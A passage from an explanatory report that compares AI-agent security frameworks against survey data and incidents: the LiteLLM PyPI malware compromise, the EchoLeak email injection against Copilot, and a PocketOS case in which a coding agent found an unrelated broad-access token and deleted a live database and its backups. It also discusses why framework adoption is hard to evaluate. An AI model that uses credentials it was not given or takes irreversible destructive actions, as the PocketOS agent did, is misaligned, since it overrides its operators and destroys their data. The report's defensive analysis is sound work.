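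The medium-sized British businesses reported attacks of every kind, including phishing emails, as often as the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents reported incidents involving AI agents alone. The populations differ, but the comparison suggests that the Alliance either surveyed companies that use agents unusually heavily or counted minor events. Its 65% figure is not a reliable estimate of the risk to an average company.

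The British survey also found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of those had security measures to manage its risks. The 24% figure probably understates protection among actual users, because companies that are only considering AI have little to protect yet. But it may overstate protection against the failures that matter most for agents, since a ban on pasting customer data into a chatbot could count as a measure.

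None of these figures shows how many companies follow OWASP's lists, ETSI's standard or NIST's guidance. They also contain little information about the causes of incidents, which are easier to see in individual cases.

### How attackers put malware into LiteLLM

LiteLLM, the package that many agent frameworks use to reach their models, had an automated process for checking and releasing new versions. The process included Trivy, a security scanner. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers say they believe that attackers had compromised Trivy and used stolen credentials to reach LiteLLM's publishing account. The attack then went as follows:

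1. The attackers bypassed the release process and uploaded two versions directly to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, and version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52.
2. Both versions had malicious code in the part of LiteLLM that passes requests to models. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file of a type that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware could run in programs that never used LiteLLM.
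3. The malware searched the computer for database passwords, cloud credentials and other keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.
4. The attackers had made a mistake. The file that ran at startup kept launching new processes until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, a company whose researchers then found the malware at 11:48, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*.
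5. FutureSearch was the first to alert PyPI. Bots flooded the public discussion of the problem with hundreds of messages, and someone using the project owner's account closed it as "not planned", as FutureSearch (2026) recorded that day.

Accounts differ on how long people could download the two versions. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes. Integrity360 reports that PyPI quarantined the package at 13:38, which makes it three hours, as Help Net Security also reported. The longer period is more plausible, because 40 minutes would mean that PyPI quarantined the package before FutureSearch had found the malware. LiteLLM also warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 may be affected. A company that relied on the 40-minute figure might wrongly decide that it did not need to replace its passwords.

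Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM. An agent framework or another tool could install it for them, and an agent's owner might not know the package was there. The Agent Control Standard's bill of materials is meant to solve this problem.

The new release exposed users who installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version. It did not reach users of the official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, because the image's list of components fixes the exact version of each one. Developers call this practice *pinning*, and OWASP recommends it.

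The evidence for pinning is unusually clear for a protective measure. It worked whether or not a company was careful in other ways, because a computer instructed to install version 1.82.6 does not fetch 1.82.8. But pinning protects only those who have chosen a safe version. A developer who pinned the newest release at 11 a.m. that day would have pinned the malware. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone approves them.

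NIST's January outline lists scanning for known flaws as a security control, but the attackers seem to have got into LiteLLM through its scanner, Trivy. Developers can keep scanning but should apply least privilege to the scanner, which does not need access to the credentials for publishing a release. LiteLLM has since built a new release process with isolated environments, and published version 1.83.0 through it on 30 March. Its team also checked the previous 20 versions, with an independent review by Veria Labs, and found no sign of the attackers.

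LiteLLM now signs its Docker images so that users can verify where they came from. This is useful, but the attackers had replaced the PyPI packages, not the Docker images.

A filter for hidden instructions would not have helped against this attack. If the vendor of the furniture maker's payment agent had installed version 1.82.8, the malware could have copied the agent's banking credential without sending the model any text.

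### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

No attacker was involved in the deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, though IT Brew dated it to May. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with a Claude model from Anthropic.

SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* describes the sequence, which took nine seconds in all. Crane gave the agent a routine task in the staging environment, a practice copy of the system. When the agent encountered a credential that did not match, it searched for another one instead of asking for help, and found a token in an unrelated file. The token belonged to PocketOS's account at Railway, the company that hosted its database. The agent used it to send a single command that deleted the storage volume holding the live database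 and its backups.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offers tokens with different levels of access, some limited to one project or one environment. The token in the file had the broadest level, which covers everything in an account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made the narrower options obvious, so the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

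Railway's website also gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but commands sent through its programming interface deleted volumes at once. The company has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface.

Railway's software had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says that PocketOS has all its data back. PocketOS and its customers had to work without the data in the meantime.

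Abdelwahab writes for Railway, which has a reputation to repair, and his post ends by recommending the company's newer products for agents. He says the predefined tools in one of them make it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". The incident contradicts this, because Railway already had safer routes and the agent bypassed them. A restricted set of tools protects a database only if the agent cannot also find a token on the disk and send a command directly.

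Several changes could have prevented the loss. If the token had been limited to the practice copy, Railway would have refused the command. If PocketOS had kept the token in a separate program that the agent could not read, as NVIDIA's testers recommend, the agent would have had no token to send. The approval step that OWASP recommends before deletions could also have worked, but only if Cursor had recognised the command as a deletion and paused. The command would have looked like an ordinary web request in the harness.

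The deletion probably meets the US agencies' definition of a control incident. Nobody told the agent to delete anything, the action was significant, and it crossed the boundary between the test copy and the live system. However, PocketOS was an ordinary customer and not part of the practices' main audience.

### The frameworks compared on four incidents

The table compares these two incidents with EchoLeak, in which one email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak company data, and with the Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents. It lists the measure that best fits each.

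| Incident | Who names the risk | A measure that would have broken the chain | Who would verify that measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | OWASP and MITRE ATLAS | Meta's Rule of Two: no unsupervised session that combines outside mail, private files and a way to send data out | No one, under Meta's rule; AIUC-1's testers could try a similar attack on a certified product |
| LiteLLM | OWASP and ETSI | OWASP's advice to lock each component to a version that the owner has checked | No one, under OWASP's lists; an ETSI assessor can check how a company manages its suppliers |
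| PocketOS | OWASP and NIST's work on agent identity | Least privilege, which OWASP, ETSI and NIST all recommend: a token limited to the practice copy | An assessor using ETSI's standard or SP 800-53, who would have to find the token first |
| Hugging Face | OWASP, under rogue agents, and the US incident practices | The US practices: an automatic shutdown when the first warnings appeared | Outside auditors, if the operator chooses to hire them |

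OWASP names the risk in all four cases, consistent with its first place in the coverage study. But naming a risk is the easiest of the three tasks, and PocketOS and OpenAI would have known without a list that an agent should not delete a live database or break into another company.

The last column is the weakest. An assessor usually starts from what a company knows about its own systems. At PocketOS, a list of the agent's permissions might have looked harmless, because nobody had given the agent the Railway token. To find the token, the assessor would have had to ask which files the agent could read and then search them for credentials. ETSI's requirement that an application have only the permissions it needs could justify such a search, but an assessor who works from the company's list would not do one.

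The column of measures makes the frameworks look better than they are, because the measures were chosen with hindsight. Anyone who knows how an incident happened can look through 72 provisions or ten practices and find one that fits. The harder test is whether a company that followed the framework beforehand would have applied the measure in the right place. EchoLeak got past the safeguards Microsoft already had, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after a warning.

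The four cases are also not a random sample. Researchers, journalists or the companies themselves published detailed accounts of each one. An invoice fraud like the furniture maker's would probably get no such account.

Even so, the cases support two individual measures, pinning and delayed deletion, though not any framework as a whole. LiteLLM's users ran the same package on the same day, and many of those who escaped did so because they had pinned its version. At Railway, the same deletion was reversible on the website but immediate through the programming interface. In both cases, one difference in design changed the outcome, which is better evidence than a high score for a framework's text.

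### Why adopters and non-adopters are hard to compare

The coverage studies, surveys and incident reports above do not compare companies that follow a framework with companies that do not. Such a comparison would be easy to get wrong.

*Selection bias* arises because companies choose whether to adopt a framework. Suppose a framework has no effect, and each year 5% of careful companies and 15% of careless ones have a serious incident with an agent. Suppose also that careful companies are more likely to adopt the framework, so they make up 80% of adopters but only 30% of non-adopters. Then 7% of adopters and 12% of non-adopters would have a serious incident each year, and the framework would appear to reduce incidents.

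adopters: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%

non-adopters: 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 15% = 12%

The adopters have about 40% fewer incidents, and a vendor could advertise this as the framework's achievement, although it did nothing.

*Reporting bias* can hide a real benefit. Researchers see only the incidents that companies notice and disclose:

recorded rate = true rate × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose a different framework halves the true incident rate from 20% to 10%. It also requires good logs, so adopters notice 90% of their incidents while other companies notice 40%. If everyone discloses what they notice, the recorded rate is 9% for adopters and 8% for non-adopters, which makes the framework look slightly harmful even though it prevents half of all incidents among adopters.

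The British survey shows that this problem arises in practice. According to NCC Group, its organisers warn that it captures only incidents that organisations could identify and were willing to report. In the survey, 69% of large businesses reported breaches or attacks, compared with 42% of the smallest. Large businesses are bigger targets and employ more people who would notice an attack. They are probably also more likely to have security measures for AI. A researcher who simply compared businesses with and without such measures could therefore conclude that the measures cause breaches.

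Comparing businesses of similar size would help, but they would still differ in many other ways. A fairer method would be to offer randomly chosen volunteer companies help with a framework, and give the other volunteers the same help a year later. Because the order of adoption would be random, the two groups would be about equally careful.

The researchers would also need to measure an outcome that does not depend on each company's own logs. For payment agents, they could use banks' records of payments that customers reported as fraudulent. A bank would learn of the €18,400 even if the furniture maker never found the white line in the invoice.

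A trial comparing serious incidents at companies with and without a framework would have to be large. If 10% of companies had a serious incident each year and the framework halved that rate, researchers would need about 430 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the rate fell from 2% to 1%, they would need about 2,300 in each group. A trial could be smaller if it measured a more common event, such as an agent refusing a forbidden action when a tester requests it, but it would then measure how agents respond to tests rather than how often companies have serious incidents.

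Insurers could contribute evidence of how well the frameworks work, because they see claims from many companies and have a reason to count them consistently. AIUC, which certifies and insures agents, may eventually have both test results and claims for the same products, though an outsider would need to check its analysis.

Older security schemes offer only indirect evidence about how well AI frameworks work. Cyber Essentials, a UK certificate for basic security, covers measures such as access limits and prompt updates. If certified companies had fewer losses, and researchers had ruled out both kinds of bias, that would support the access limits that PocketOS lacked, but it would not show that anyone can protect an agent from malicious text it has to read. Even the advice on updates does not always suit AI applications, since the compromised version of LiteLLM mainly put at risk people who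 installed it on the day it came out.
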